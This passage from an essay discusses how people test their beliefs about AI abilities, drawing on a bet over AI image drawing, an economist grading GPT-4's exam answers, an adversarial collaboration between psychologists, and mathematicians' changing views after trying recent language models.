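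In June 2025 a new model drew all five scenes, and the judge both sides had named at the start agreed that Alexander had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he thought the evaluators had been right to reject the earlier pictures. His forecast was correct, but he had misjudged those pictures under rules he wrote himself. The commenter had argued that drawing such scenes would take a real understanding of meaning, but the bet tested only whether AI could draw them.

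Caplan marked his own exams and knew which answers came from GPT-4. One reader accused him of taking points off GPT-4 when it disagreed with his politics. Caplan could have mixed its answers in with his students' and marked them all blind, though this would have worked only if he couldn't recognize the AI's style.

Opponents can also agree on a test and then disagree about the result. In 2001 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, ran joint experiments on a common mistake in judging probabilities. They published the results together, with separate interpretations. A test works better if both sides write down beforehand which results would count against their view, and by how much.

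### Trying current systems

Many mathematicians changed their minds after using the models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes people who had dismissed AI as too error-prone, then tried it and were surprised to find that it could help them do new mathematics. Some did in a day what had once taken weeks or months. These were early adopters, so we can't tell from the article how many others tried the same models and gave up. Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that mathematicians who had used only earlier models didn't yet fully appreciate how useful the new ones were.

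Trying a model shows what it can do for one person, on one kind of problem, at one time. The article that quotes Sutherland also said AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. That was no longer true by the autumn of 2026. A mathematician who had carefully tested every public model could easily have made the same mistake, because the systems that solved those problems were internal.

In August 2025, Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote down how useful language models were for his research, and he did so again a year later. Having both records makes it harder for him to misremember what he used to think. In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), he makes no predictions and warns that mathematicians who work differently will find the models more or less useful than he does.
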